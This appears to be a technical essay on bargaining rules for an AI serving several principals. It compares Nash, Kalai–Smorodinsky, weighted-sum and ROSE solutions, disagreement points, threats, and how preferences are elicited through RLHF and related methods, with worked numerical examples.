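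For a bargaining solver, sensitivity to unused options seems the more serious fault. The range of candidate policies depends partly on how engineers weight the principals' requirements in training, and more lopsided weightings can produce more extreme policies. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, B's representatives would therefore have a reason to demand a training run that heavily favours B, even if they expected nobody to accept the resulting policy. Engineers could reduce the problem by calculating the best possible result for each principal separately, but that might be difficult in a realistic world model. Nash's rule requires only the policies in serious contention, but under it A may have grounds to complain when someone discovers a better compromise.

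Both rules can disadvantage a party that is averse to risk. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union, with only the tariff it may charge on imports from the Union left to settle. If both sides are indifferent to risk, both rules set the tariff halfway between their ideal rates, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the country becomes more averse to risk, its tariff falls to one-third under Nash's rule and to 0.38 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Among states bargaining over a powerful AI, the one most averse to risk could therefore expect a worse deal under either rule.

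### Weighted sums

Harsanyi's theorem implies that the Nash solution also maximizes some weighted sum of the principals' utilities, because the solution is Pareto optimal and A and B are using the same probabilities. Each principal's weight is proportional to one divided by its gain, which gives weights of 4 for A and 5 for B. With these weights, X and Y tie at 58, and Z scores 57. A planner that knew only the weights would be indifferent between X, Y and every lottery between them, so it would also need to know the odds in the Nash solution's lottery.

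The two approaches therefore differ mainly in where the weights come from. Nash's rule derives them from the bargaining problem, while a weighted sum requires the designer to set them beforehand, using some way of comparing benefits to different people. The unweighted sum also ignores the disagreement point, so it would still choose X, which gives B only 2, if B could get 3 by walking away.

One way to avoid comparing people directly is to put everyone's utilities on a standard scale, from 0 for the worst available policy to 1 for the best. In the example, the totals are then 1 for X, about 1.02 for Y and 1 for Z, so Y wins. But suppose someone adds a useless policy that gives A −88 and B 1, which is worse for both principals than any of the others. Its only effect is to stretch A's scale, which makes the differences between X, Y and Z tiny on that scale, and the solver now chooses Z. Greaves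 and Cotton-Barratt discuss this weakness and suggest setting the scales using only Pareto-optimal policies. With that change, they find weighted sums and Nash's rule about equally good at ignoring useless options.

They tentatively prefer one version of the weighted sum for other reasons, including a difficulty with bargains that cover several issues. In their example, two equally weighted moral theories must settle two questions. The first theory slightly prefers killing one person to letting two die, but cares much more about spending a million dollars on preventing human extinction rather than on helping homeless people. The second slightly prefers to help the homeless, but cares much more about not killing anyone. If each theory's disagreement point is its worst result, applying Nash's rule to each question separately leads to a coin flip both times, which gives each theory an expected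 value of 0 on the example's numbers. If the two questions go into one bargain, each theory gives way on the question it cares less about, and both get 9. A weighted sum with equal weights on these scales would give both theories 9 whether the questions were settled separately or together.

Dalrymple's solver avoids the worst of this problem by comparing whole policies, but the time limits could bring it back. If the top-level policy lasted a week and the principals then bargained over the next one, neither side could easily trade a concession now for a better deal later.

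### The case for and against lotteries

Lotteries improve slightly on Y, and Nash's proof also requires them. They make every weighted average of the policies' gains available, which guarantees that exactly one pair of expected gains has the largest product. Suppose there were only two policies, one with a gain of 10 for A and 1 for B, and the other with a gain of 1 for A and 10 for B. Both products would be 10, so the rule would not select one over the other. A fair coin toss between them gives each principal an expected gain of 5.5, for a product of 30.25.

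In the main example, the lottery raises the product by only about 1%, and B would rather have Y for certain. The larger problem is that B may not accept the result of the draw. B agreed to a lottery worth 5.5, but if the one-in-eight chance comes up, the AI runs X and B gets 2, barely more than the 1 it expected without any agreement. A public source of random numbers would show B that nobody had cheated, but B might still want to withdraw. Dalrymple does not say whether the principals vote on deployment before or after the draw. If they vote afterwards, a large enough group of losers could reject the result, which would make the solver's expected utilities inaccurate.

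Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a deeper objection using the example of a donor, James, who cannot decide whether money does more good fighting poverty or helping animals. Many people in his position would be inclined to divide the money. Nash's rule can recommend this, but it ranks tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to one cause just as highly, provided each moral theory expects the same utility from both plans. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin.

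Likewise, a policy guaranteed to give A 7.625 and B 5.5 would have exactly the same score as the lottery, even if the lottery were between policies that ran for decades. In principle, utilities already include each principal's attitude to risk, so B should have no complaint. But this relies heavily on accurate utilities, which are difficult to get from states or large populations. A designer could reasonably set the solver to choose a guaranteed compromise over a lottery whenever the two score the same.

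### Which compromises people prefer

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested whether people find the options with the highest product fair, which the axioms cannot show. American adults recruited online imagined that their local health department wanted advice on three proposals affecting three equally large groups, and picked the "best compromise". The benefits were shorter waits for appointments, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper visits to the doctor.

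In one scenario, the first proposal would cut the cost of a visit by $51 for one group and $1 for each of the other two. The second would save one group $1 and the other two $101 each. The third would save every group $51. The second has the highest sum of savings, $203 against $153 for the third, but the third has by far the highest product.

The main experiment used 18 scenarios in which the sum and the product favoured different proposals. Each scenario appeared with all four kinds of benefit, and three people judged each version, giving 216 answers per condition. There were four conditions, with 102 participants in each. One group saw only the numbers. The other three also saw a bar chart in which the proposal with the highest sum covered the largest area, a three-dimensional chart in which the proposal with the highest product had the largest volume, or both charts.

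| | Numbers only | With the area chart |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the proposal with the highest product | 116 of 216 (54%) | 165 of 216 (76%) |
| Chose the proposal with the highest sum | 37 of 216 (17%) | 26 of 216 (12%) |
| Chose the proposal favoured by both rules, in scenarios where they agreed | 56 of 132 (42%) | 97 of 132 (73%) |

Guessing would have produced about 33% in every row. Support for the product in the other two conditions fell between these results, at 145 and 158 answers out of 216. The area chart should have helped the sum, if anything, yet support for the product was highest there. The result for numbers alone is less convincing because, even when both rules favoured the same proposal, participants picked it in only 42% of those answers. This suggests that many of them found the bare numbers hard to follow.

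The product also did better than two other rules that give weight to equality. One subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum, and the other depends only on the outcome for the worst-off group. Moore and colleagues tried many sizes of penalty, and wherever the penalised sum and the product gave different answers, participants preferred the product's. Results were similar in scenarios that used random numbers from 1 to 101. They also checked how often the sum and the product would give different answers in existing collections of moral choices. In one set of dilemmas about self-driving cars, the answers differed in 89 of 12,600 cases.

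These experiments support the product's protection of people who would otherwise get almost nothing, but they provide much less evidence for the rest of Nash's theory. Participants were outsiders with no stake of their own, judging a fixed list of proposals without lotteries. The groups' fallback positions did not differ, so nobody had to decide whether a party with a stronger alternative deserved more. Dollars and minutes also mean roughly the same thing for every group, which makes adding them up unusually reasonable. Participants mostly rejected the sum anyway, so their reason was probably not that the utilities of different principals have no common scale, which is the reason that matters most to a solver.

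## The outcome without agreement and how it tilts the bargain

The Nash solution measures gains from the disagreement point, so a principal can get a better deal by having less to lose if the talks fail. In the earlier example, A expected 2 and B expected 1 without an agreement. Suppose A's figure rises to 6, perhaps because A has built a fairly good AI of its own, while the policies and everyone's preferences stay the same. X still gives A 12 and B 2, Y gives them 7 and 6, and Z gives them 3 and 9.

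Y now offers A a gain of only 1, down from 5, and Z is worse for A than walking away. If the solver chooses X with probability p and Y otherwise, A's expected gain is 1 + 5p and B's is still 5 − 4p. The product is

(1 + 5p) × (5 − 4p) = 5 + 21p − 20p²

This is largest where its slope, 21 − 40p, is zero, so p is 0.525, up from 0.125. A's expected utility rises from 7.625 to 7 + 5 × 0.525 = 9.625, and B's falls from 5.5 to 6 − 4 × 0.525 = 3.9.

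A benefits from its own AI without ever using it. The same calculation works for any disagreement values dA and dB that leave the solution somewhere between X and Y:

p = (2 + 4dA − 5dB) / 40

Each point added to A's alternative raises A's utility from the deal by half a point and lowers B's by 0.4.

### Staying above each side's alternative

A Pareto optimal policy can still leave one side worse off than it would be without an agreement. Critch therefore wants policies that also give each side at least its "best alternative to negotiated agreement" (BATNA), which is what it expects to get at the disagreement point.

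Sensible weights do not guarantee this. In the original example, A has a weight of 4 and B has a weight of 5, so X and Y tie, as does every lottery between them. Suppose A could get 8 by walking away and B could get 3. A would refuse any lottery with less than a 20% chance of X, and B would refuse any with more than a 75% chance of X. A planner given only the weights might pick Y and lose A's cooperation.

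Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions very slightly so that the edge of the feasible set curves and each pair of weights picks out a single outcome. He considers the lack of a single outcome one of the easier open problems in his framework. Nash's rule avoids this problem, but the solver then needs a figure for how well each side would do without an agreement, which the principals have reason to exaggerate.

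### Candidates for the disagreement point

Two people haggling over a car know that the seller keeps it if they fail to agree. Nobody can be as sure what would happen if the principals of a superintelligent AI failed to agree, and each plausible answer favours somebody.

An obvious candidate for the outcome without agreement is the course the world is already on. Somebody would have to forecast it anyway for the reports that Dalrymple wants stakeholders to receive before they vote. This choice favours principals who are content with the way things are going, such as a rich country or a company that leads its market, because they can most easily do without a deal. The forecast would be very uncertain, because it would have to cover years of politics and technology, and Dalrymple wants the world model to assume very little about human decisions. If the solver judged the current course by its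 worst case, as it judges policies, it might rate that course as close to catastrophe for everyone.

The current course may also include a race to build the most powerful AI, which is the alternative that worries Critch. The prospect of a race gives a stronger bargaining position to whoever expects to win it and thinks winning is safe. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning and B has 40%. If the winner's AI is well aligned, the winner gets its favourite policy, worth 12 to A or 9 to B, and the loser gets 0. Otherwise both get 0. If both sides put the risk of bad alignment at 50%, A expects 3.6 from the race and B expects 1.8, and the Nash solution gives them about 7.9 and 5.3. If A alone thinks the risk is only 10%, A expects 6.48 from the race, and the solution shifts to about 9.4 for A and 4.1 for B, so A gains from its lower estimate of the risk even if that estimate is wrong.

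Overconfidence on both sides can make agreement impossible. If each side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and puts the risk at 10%, A expects 8.64 and B expects 6.48. No policy or lottery in the example gives both that much. In a note that Kolly and Segerie published, Dalrymple was more hopeful than some others about this. He thought many decision-makers already saw a real chance of catastrophe even for the winner, and that enough of the rest could be persuaded.

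A single forecast of the race may not be enough, because how the parties fight depends on what they are fighting over. In *Endogenous bargaining power*, Esteban and Sákovics replace the fixed disagreement point with a function that gives the result of open conflict for each set of possible outcomes. The final agreement can then be seen as the limit of many partial agreements, each reflecting the parties' relative power at that stage. For example, two states that had already agreed to share medical AI might fight less fiercely over what remained.

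A designer could avoid forecasting what would happen without agreement by using human extinction, or no future at all, as the baseline for measuring every gain. This favours whoever minds extinction least. A principal who thinks it would be better if nobody else were born might see few policies as an improvement, and could hold out for its own favourite. A principal who cares a great deal about survival would see almost any policy as a huge gain, and so would have little influence over the details. Extinction is easy to describe, but it's hard to measure how bad each principal thinks it would be, and few principals would accept that walking away makes extinction certain.

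Dalrymple himself chose the random dictator policy. In the example, this means tossing a coin between X, A's favourite, and Z, B's favourite, which gives A 7.5 and B 5.5 on average. The Nash solution barely improves on that, at about 7.56 and 5.55, because Y is only slightly better than the coin toss. The principals can gain much more by agreeing when each one's favourite is bad for the other. If each would get 10 from its own favourite and 0 from the other's, a compromise could give both 8, compared with the 5 they expect from the toss.

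A disagreement point that gives every principal the same chance of control favours those who would probably lose a race. Specifying it requires only each principal's favourite policy, with no forecast of world politics. But it isn't what would happen if the talks failed, so a state that expected to win a race could still do better by leaving.

It also rewards a party whose preferred policy harms the other. Suppose training finds another policy, W, that gives B 10 and A −16. B would choose W if it had control, so the coin toss is now worth −2 to A and 6 to B. The Nash solution moves all the way to Z, and A's expected utility falls from about 7.56 to 3, even though the solver would never run W.

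### Defaults in the moral parliament tool

Software for charitable donors provides some evidence on how much this choice matters. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a Moral Parliament Tool based on the idea of a parliament of moral outlooks. Its delegates score each project by how much it promotes what their outlook values. The user can then combine the scores using Nash bargaining, several kinds of voting or other methods.

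In an online discussion, a member of the team wrote that the results of Nash bargaining were very sensitive to the choice of default, and that true bargains could be quite rare with plausible defaults. The team first used a default in which each outlook spent its own share of the budget as it liked. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe the intuitive appeal of a similar rule, which divides donations in proportion to one's confidence in each moral theory. Under the team's default, however, each outlook often had a project that suited it very well, so everyone preferred the default to any change. A default of zero value for everyone did produce compromises, but many of the bargainers would rather have kept their own share.

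The team member gave an example with two outlooks, one concerned about suffering everywhere and the other only about what happens locally. Measured from the world's current course, one option gives them gains of 2 and 10, and another gives them 4 and 6. Under Nash's rule, the second option is chosen because the product of its gains is 24, compared with 20 for the first. Measured from the worst possible outcome, the gains become 10,002 and 12 for the first option, and 10,004 and 8 for the second. The first option now has the higher product, about 120,000 compared with 80,000, because switching to the second would raise the universal outlook's gain by only 0.02% and cut the local outlook's by a third. The universal outlook loses influence because the worst outcome would be so terrible for it.

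This was an informal remark about dividing charitable budgets, and the team had not published a study of defaults. But the own-share default has a close parallel in AI, where each principal could run its own system on its own computers. If that seemed safe and nobody interfered with anyone else, a shared AI might have little to offer. In the same discussion, an advocate of Nash bargaining conceded that defaults were a problem, especially in bargains among many people. The advocate expected to have to sacrifice some party or some desirable property to make such a bargain workable, and accepted that taking part might then no longer be rational for everyone.

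### Threats

A principal may also be able to change the disagreement point deliberately. Nash studied this in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In his model, each side first chooses a threat that it must carry out if they don't agree, and announces it to the other. Each side then demands a certain utility. If the demands are compatible, both sides get what they asked for. Otherwise, both threats take effect. Laengle (2021), in *Articulating bargaining theories*, counts Nash's demand game among the first models of the negotiating process itself.

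Because both sides can foresee how the bargaining will end, each chooses its threat to improve its final deal. In the example, the formula for p means that A wants 4dA − 5dB to be as large as possible and B wants it to be as small as possible, so A can gain by lowering B's disagreement value as well as by raising its own. Suppose A threatens sabotage that would lower A's value by 1 and B's by 4. The disagreement values change from 2 and 1 to 1 and −3, and p becomes 0.525. A gets 9.625 and B gets 3.9, the same as when A built a good AI of its own.

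If B answers with a threat that would lower B's disagreement value by 1 and A's by 4, the disagreement values fall to −3 for A and −4 for B. The agreement then returns most of the way to where it was before the threats, giving A 8.25 and B 5. The two threats largely cancel out in their effect on the agreement, but they make a breakdown much worse for both sides.

Nash's model assumes that threats are binding. Once talks have failed, A would be better off not carrying out the sabotage, so B has reason to doubt the threat unless something forces A to follow through. A superintelligent AI might make such commitments more believable, for example if B could inspect its program.

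### Fallbacks that do not reward cruelty

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post in the pseudonymous writer Diffractor's series *Unifying Bargaining*, criticises the cooperative–competitive (CoCo) value for rewarding threats. This rule applies when the parties can pay each other. They maximise their total payoff and share the surplus over a fallback equally, so each side's best fallback strategy is the one that maximises its own payoff minus the other's. For example, someone who invents a costless way to do $1,000 of harm can demand $500 not to use it.

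For example, a company owns a data centre that is worth $40 million to it if kept for its own use. Using the centre for a joint project would be worth $30 million to the company and $50 million to a state. If keeping the centre is the fallback, the joint project adds $40 million to the total. The CoCo value gives the company $60 million and the state $20 million, so the state pays the company $30 million. If the company could also sabotage the state's systems, costing the state $100 million and leaving itself with nothing, the CoCo value would give the company $90 million and the state a loss of $10 million.

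Diffractor blames the assumption that having more options should never reduce a player's payoff. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, a driver whose car has no steering wheel does well because the other has to swerve. Adding a steering wheel to that car leaves its driver worse off.

Diffractor instead proposes that the fallback should be a correlated equilibrium, a plan that neither side would gain by departing from, perhaps coordinated by a shared random signal such as a traffic light. The company would then fall back on using its own data centre, because sabotage would cost it $40 million. But there may be many such equilibria, and Diffractor had no principled way to choose one or to extend the idea to many players. One reader objected that a player might sensibly commit to a harsh fallback because it improves the bargain. The reader suggested using whatever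 would really happen if talks failed, but noted that bargainers who reach agreement never find out what that is.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE ("Random-Order Surplus Extraction") value, also assumes that the parties can pay each other. In the two-player version, one side moves first. It can choose its action and pay the other side just enough to make cooperation worthwhile. The second side then offers the first the same payoff for joining the best overall plan, and keeps the rest. The ROSE value is the average result over both orders. In the data-centre example, the company can always get $40 million by itself, so the state has to pay it only $10 million to join the project. Each ends up with $40 million, whether or not the company is capable of sabotage.

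| Rule | Company and state, no sabotage possible | Company and state, sabotage possible |
|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | 60 and 20 | 90 and −10 |
| Correlated-equilibrium fallback | 60 and 20 | 60 and 20 |
| ROSE value | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 |

For this simple case, where one side acts and the other can only pay, Diffractor proved that ROSE is the only solution that meets five conditions. Each side must get at least what it could guarantee alone, and no joint gain may be left unused. Duplicate options must not change the result, and neither must costless threats. The side that acts must never lose from having more options. Rewarding the company more generously would break one of these conditions.

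The result can seem harsh on whoever supplies something valuable. A reader gave the example of a baker who can sell a loaf or throw it away. Once the bread is baked, the buyer can pay one cent under the ROSE value. To recover the cost of the ingredients, the baker must make a deal before baking. A company that had already spent billions on training an AI could be in the same position.

The idea also applies when the principals cannot pay each other, as with A and B. Nash's rule balances their weighted gains over disagreement, while a ROSE point balances their weighted losses from the best outcome each could get without making the other prefer disagreement. Under ROSE, the disagreement point matters only because it limits how much each side can ask for.

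| Values without agreement, A and B | Nash solution, A and B | ROSE point, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 (original) | 7.625 and 5.5 | 7.625 and 5.5 |
| 6 and 1 (A builds its own AI) | 9.625 and 3.9 | 9.03 and 4.375 |
| 1 and −3 (A threatens sabotage) | 9.625 and 3.9 | 7.625 and 5.5 |

The two rules agree in the top row only because of the numbers in the example. When A builds its own AI, B can ask for at most 6.75 instead of 9, because A would leave if B asked for more. A therefore gets a better deal under both rules. The threat of sabotage helps A only under Nash's rule. Every ROSE point is at least as good for both sides as tossing a coin to decide who chooses, provided the winner cannot choose something the loser would walk away from. That limit excludes the hostile policy W, but it requires a realistic disagreement point as well as the coin toss.

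ROSE's guarantee covers harm that a player could add to any outcome, whatever the other side did, but a player can still gain from a conditional threat, such as ruining every option except the one it wants. The reward depends on how much the player gains by getting its way, not on how much harm it threatens. Diffractor later reported a candidate solution that provably avoids this problem but still needed a lot of work. In bargaining without payments, there can also be several ROSE points, which leaves the parties to bargain over which to use. Diffractor had not extended the theory to players with different priors, an extension that a solver for real states would need.

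### Making failure less costly

Another approach is to limit the damage if bargaining fails, without changing the terms of the bargain. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes agreements to reduce the costs of conflict while bargaining as if those costs were unchanged. All parties benefit whatever their original strategies, and they need not agree on what is fair. A related post from the center, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024), reports that agents who are transparent enough to one another have individual incentives to avoid catastrophic failures. If they all adopt the right strategies, each does at least as well as it would under the possible trade it likes least.

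The parties might not adopt such an agreement, because one of them may already have made a commitment that rules it out. Even if they did adopt it, A's threat would still affect the terms. A and B could agree that A would carry out a harmless substitute for sabotage if talks failed. But they would bargain as if the sabotage were real, so B would still get only 3.9 under Nash's rule.

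## Obtaining each stakeholder's utilities and beliefs

To apply Nash's rule, a solver needs each principal's expected gain from every candidate policy, compared with having no agreement. If the principals disagree about the facts, it may also need each principal's probabilities. No state, company or person has these numbers readily available.

Each principal can use any scale and zero point for its utilities, as long as its disagreement value uses the same ones, but the relative strength of its preferences matters. In the earlier example, B assigns 1 to no agreement, 6 to policy Y and 9 to policy Z. Compared with no agreement, B therefore gains five-eighths as much from Y as from Z.

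### Asking about gambles

The Open Agency Architecture's AI elicitors could find that fraction by asking about gambles. An elicitor would offer B either Y for certain or a lottery between Z and no agreement, then adjust the odds until B had no preference, which would happen at a 62.5% chance of Z. This measures how strongly B prefers one policy to another and puts the disagreement value on the same scale as the policies. It does not put B's utilities on the same scale as A's, but that is necessary only if the solver adds up utilities.

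A score in physical units is less informative. In the river example, the downstream state's score was minus the largest shortfall in flow. Averaging that score treats a guaranteed shortfall of 10 as being as bad as a 10% chance of a shortfall of 100. A state whose crops can survive any shortfall up to 50 would prefer the guaranteed shortfall, so the elicitor would have to ask about gambles here too. Those questions are hard to answer when they are about events nobody has lived through.

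An elicitor does not need to ask about everything. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) contrasts combinatorial auctions, which collect all the parties' private utilities at once, with a mediator who asks a few questions at a time until finding a Pareto-optimal deal. Some evidence suggests that AI systems would be good mediators. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), AI mediators suggested trade-offs more than five times as often as human mediators did. They also helped the two sides create more joint value in disputes with a lot of room for mutual gain. These disputes were between buyers and sellers, though, and a state's preferences over decades of AI policy would be much harder to elicit.

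### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models usually learn preferences from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, and an algorithm fits a reward function that predicts their choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers answer y to answer z is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

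Here r is the reward. A difference of 1 means the person picks y about 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means about 95%.

The formula uses only the difference in rewards, so comparisons can't determine the zero point. The scale depends on how consistently people answer. If a principal's representatives always agree, that principal will seem to care a great deal. This would distort a sum of utilities but not a product of gains.

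Both rules have trouble measuring strength of preference, because they assume that people choose more consistently when more is at stake. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a counterexample. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so a model fitted to these choices would treat the two improvements as equally important. They prove that no algorithm using only such choices can always find the AI model that a developer would most prefer.

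Their alternative is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgments, and labellers reported that each took only about 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that every extra dollar is worth the same to the person paying. A rich state that offered ten times as much for everything would gain no advantage in a bargaining solver that used Nash's rule.

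Designers face a further problem if they pool comparisons from different people. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, comparisons contain too little information to maximise average utility among people with different preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that populations with fundamentally different preferences can produce the same comparisons.

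### Inferring values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would make someone's behaviour sensible. This narrows down their utilities even less. Doubling every reward changes no choice, and if every outcome had a reward of zero, any behaviour would be optimal. Designers have to add assumptions to rule out such answers.

Behaviour also depends on both values and beliefs. If the downstream state builds a reservoir, it may think that a drought is likely or that a drought would be terrible. A 10% chance of losing 100 and a 20% chance of losing 50 have the same expected loss, so they justify the same reservoir. A solver that evaluates each principal's interests using that principal's own forecast would need the correct probability and loss. Past behaviour is also weak evidence of the disagreement value, because no state has ever rejected a deal over a superintelligent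 AI.

Critch describes a cooperative version of the method, in which the person knows the machine is learning and can teach it. He suggests that a machine should probably learn people's priors as well as their utilities. The cooperative version assumes that the person and the machine share one goal, but a principal competing for influence over the machine may prefer to teach it something false.

### How errors change the bargain

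Nash's rule multiplies the principals' gains, so an error of a given size distorts the product most when the gain is small. If policy X gives A a gain of 10 and B a gain of 1, overestimating A's gain by 0.5 raises the product by 5%, while overestimating B's by the same amount raises it by 50%. The rule is meant to protect principals with little to gain, so it depends most on estimates of small gains, which are the easiest to get wrong.

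A wrong zero point can remove the protection. Suppose we know everything about A's and B's utilities from comparisons except the zero point, and a designer adds the same constant to every utility to keep the numbers positive. The solver then multiplies these shifted utilities without subtracting disagreement values.

| Constant added | Product for X | Product for Y | Product for Z |
|---|---|---|---|
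| 0 | 24 | 42 | 27 |
| 10 | 264 | 272 | 247 |
| 100 | 11,424 | 11,342 | 11,227 |

The solver chooses Y for any constant below 18 and X for any constant above it. A large constant makes the product behave like a sum, so X can win even though it gives B almost nothing. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), designers usually leave the fallback implicit. They could avoid the problem by including "no agreement" among the options that people compare, so that the learned differences measure gains over the fallback.

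Mistakes about strength of preference also matter. The same work describes two parties dividing a pie. One party's utility equals its share, and the other's is the square root of its share, which makes it averse to risk. The Nash solution gives the risk-averse party a third of the pie. But if the parties choose between two certain slices, both will pick the larger, so their choices don't reveal which one is risk-averse. A solver that treated the risk-averse party as indifferent to risk would give it half.

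### Bargaining over learned preferences

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to combine learned preferences with Nash's product. In the paper's example, half the population ranks three options in one order and the other half ranks them in reverse. Pooling the two groups' comparisons produces a three-way tie. If the designer keeps the comparisons separate, maximizing the product selects the middle option, which gives each group half of its maximum reward.

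Their method fits a reward function for each party but assumes that all the functions depend on a few shared features, so one party's answers help to estimate another party's function. It then scores each policy by the lowest product consistent with the data and chooses the policy with the highest score. The bound on the resulting loss shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. The bound also depends on whether people have compared options like those the best policy would choose.

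Zhong and colleagues don't use a disagreement point. They add a large enough constant to the rewards to keep them all positive, and acknowledge that a different constant could lead to a different policy.

Later work has mostly dealt with computation. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) breaks the problem into simpler ones that existing methods for weighted sums can solve. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) trains a generative model to propose a division directly, without mapping out all the Pareto-optimal outcomes. Every proposal left both sides at least as well off as their fallbacks. On artificial problems, the model's Nash efficiency, a measure of how close it came to the exact solution, was 99.45%. On two collections of human negotiations it was 88.67% and 54.24%, which was 20 to 60 percentage points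 better than generative models without the guidance. But the model takes each side's disagreement value as an input, so someone still has to determine those values.

Two other experiments produced compromises without asking anyone for utilities. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trained a language model to negotiate between pairs of invented personas. Over 1,900 training steps, its average alignment score rose from about 4.1 to 4.6, and the average number of rounds needed to agree fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. Failed negotiations earned zero reward, which in effect gave every persona the same disagreement value. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) repeatedly retrained a model on outputs that two groups had selected. When the groups' favourites were far enough apart, the final mixture matched a weighted Nash solution.

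### Bargaining without utilities

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) uses even less information. Its mediator knows only the direction in which each party would most like to move from the current proposal. The mediator can estimate this direction by suggesting small changes and asking each party whether it prefers them.

Suppose two parties are choosing a point on a line from 0 to 1. One wants 0 and the other wants 1. Each party's loss is the square of the distance from its favourite point, or 1 if they fail to agree. The Nash solution is the midpoint. If the first party's loss is instead the fourth power of the distance, that party still ranks every point in the same order, but the Nash solution moves to about 0.6. The preferred directions are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only directions can find the Nash solution in both.

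The mediator therefore uses a different rule, the Direction-based Bargaining Solution (DiBS). At each step it adds up the parties' preferred directions, giving more weight to parties further from their favourite outcome. On the line, this leads to the midpoint in both cases. Without the extra weight, the two opposite directions would cancel and the mediator would stay where it started.

In one test, ten agents chose positions on a plane, and DiBS, Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule all gave reasonable results. Gupta and colleagues then squared the costs of half the agents, keeping each cost's sign. This shifted the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky results strongly in those agents' favour but did not change the DiBS result. In a second test, ten investors shared a portfolio, and the mediator had to estimate directions from comparisons. More comparisons brought the result closer to the one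 obtained with exact directions, and portfolios with more stocks needed more comparisons.

In a follow-up, *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning*, Murthy, Gupta and colleagues (2025) treated ten tasks for a simulated robot arm as the bargaining parties. They distorted the reward for one task at a time, for example by raising it to the fourth power, and measured how many tasks the robot completed. The table compares DiBS with a plain sum, a version of Nash's rule (Nash-MTL) and a method that tries to help the worst-performing task (FAMO). Each figure is an average over ten runs.

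| Method | No distortion | Reaching | Opening a window | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiBS | 89% | 85% | 92% | 70% |
| Nash-MTL | 97% | training failed | training failed | training failed |
| FAMO | 92% | 70% | 83% | 57% |
| Plain sum | 85% | 48% | 20% | 23% |

DiBS did worse than Nash's rule when rewards were undistorted but much better when they were distorted. That makes it attractive when designers know only how a principal ranks outcomes.

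DiBS has serious drawbacks for a bargaining solver, however. Raising a cost to the fourth power changes which gambles a party would accept, and DiBS ignores that difference. It also ignores the disagreement point, so a party could end up worse off than if it had walked away. Finally, it measures distances between options, and those distances depend on how someone describes the options. If the mediator recorded the square of each position on the line, DiBS would settle at about 0.71 instead of 0.5. Candidate policies for an AI have no obvious measure of distance.

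### Exaggeration

Most of this work assumes that people answer truthfully. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) notes that combining conflicting preferences is also a problem of mechanism design, the study of rules that still work when people answer strategically. Under DiBS, if one party's favourite point is 0.4 and the other's is 1, the first party can move the outcome from 0.7 to 0.5 by claiming that its favourite is 0. Under Nash's rule, the risk-averse party in the pie example can raise its share from a third to a half by claiming to be indifferent to risk.

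*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines two methods for learning from people with different preferences, including the pessimistic approach of Zhong and colleagues. Neither method makes honest labelling the best strategy. In the worst case, one dishonest labeller could make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about something nobody cared about.

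If honest reporting is always every labeller's best strategy under a method, then with k labellers that method can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average utility. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either obey one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each labeller's preferences separately and use the median on each feature, because an extreme answer can't pull a median far, as it can an average. Under extra assumptions about the available policies, labellers gain less from lying as the data grow, and the policy approaches the best one as both the data and the number of labellers grow. This could suit a survey of thousands of citizens, but it offers much less to two or three states, because a median means little with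 so few reports.

Critch was most specific about exaggerated alternatives. A principal can overstate what it would get without an agreement so that the other side offers it more. In the main example, A could claim to have built a good AI of its own and get the same better deal as if it had. But suppose the alternatives are really worth 2 to A and 1 to B, and A claims 9 while B claims 5. Any lottery that gives A at least 9 gives B at most 4.4, so the solver finds no acceptable deal. They get 2 and 1, although honest reports would have given them 7.625 and 5.5.

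### What the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

For this problem, Critch refers readers to the literature on incentives, including a 1983 paper by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. Their theorem concerns a seller with one item and a possible buyer. Each knows privately what the item is worth to them, and neither can be sure that a sale would benefit both. No trading rule can then do all of the following:

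- make honesty each side's best strategy when the other is honest
- give both sides a reason to take part
- work without an outside subsidy
- produce a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1 million, then even under the best rule, no sale happens when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by less than $250,000. On average, about 16% of the possible gains are lost.

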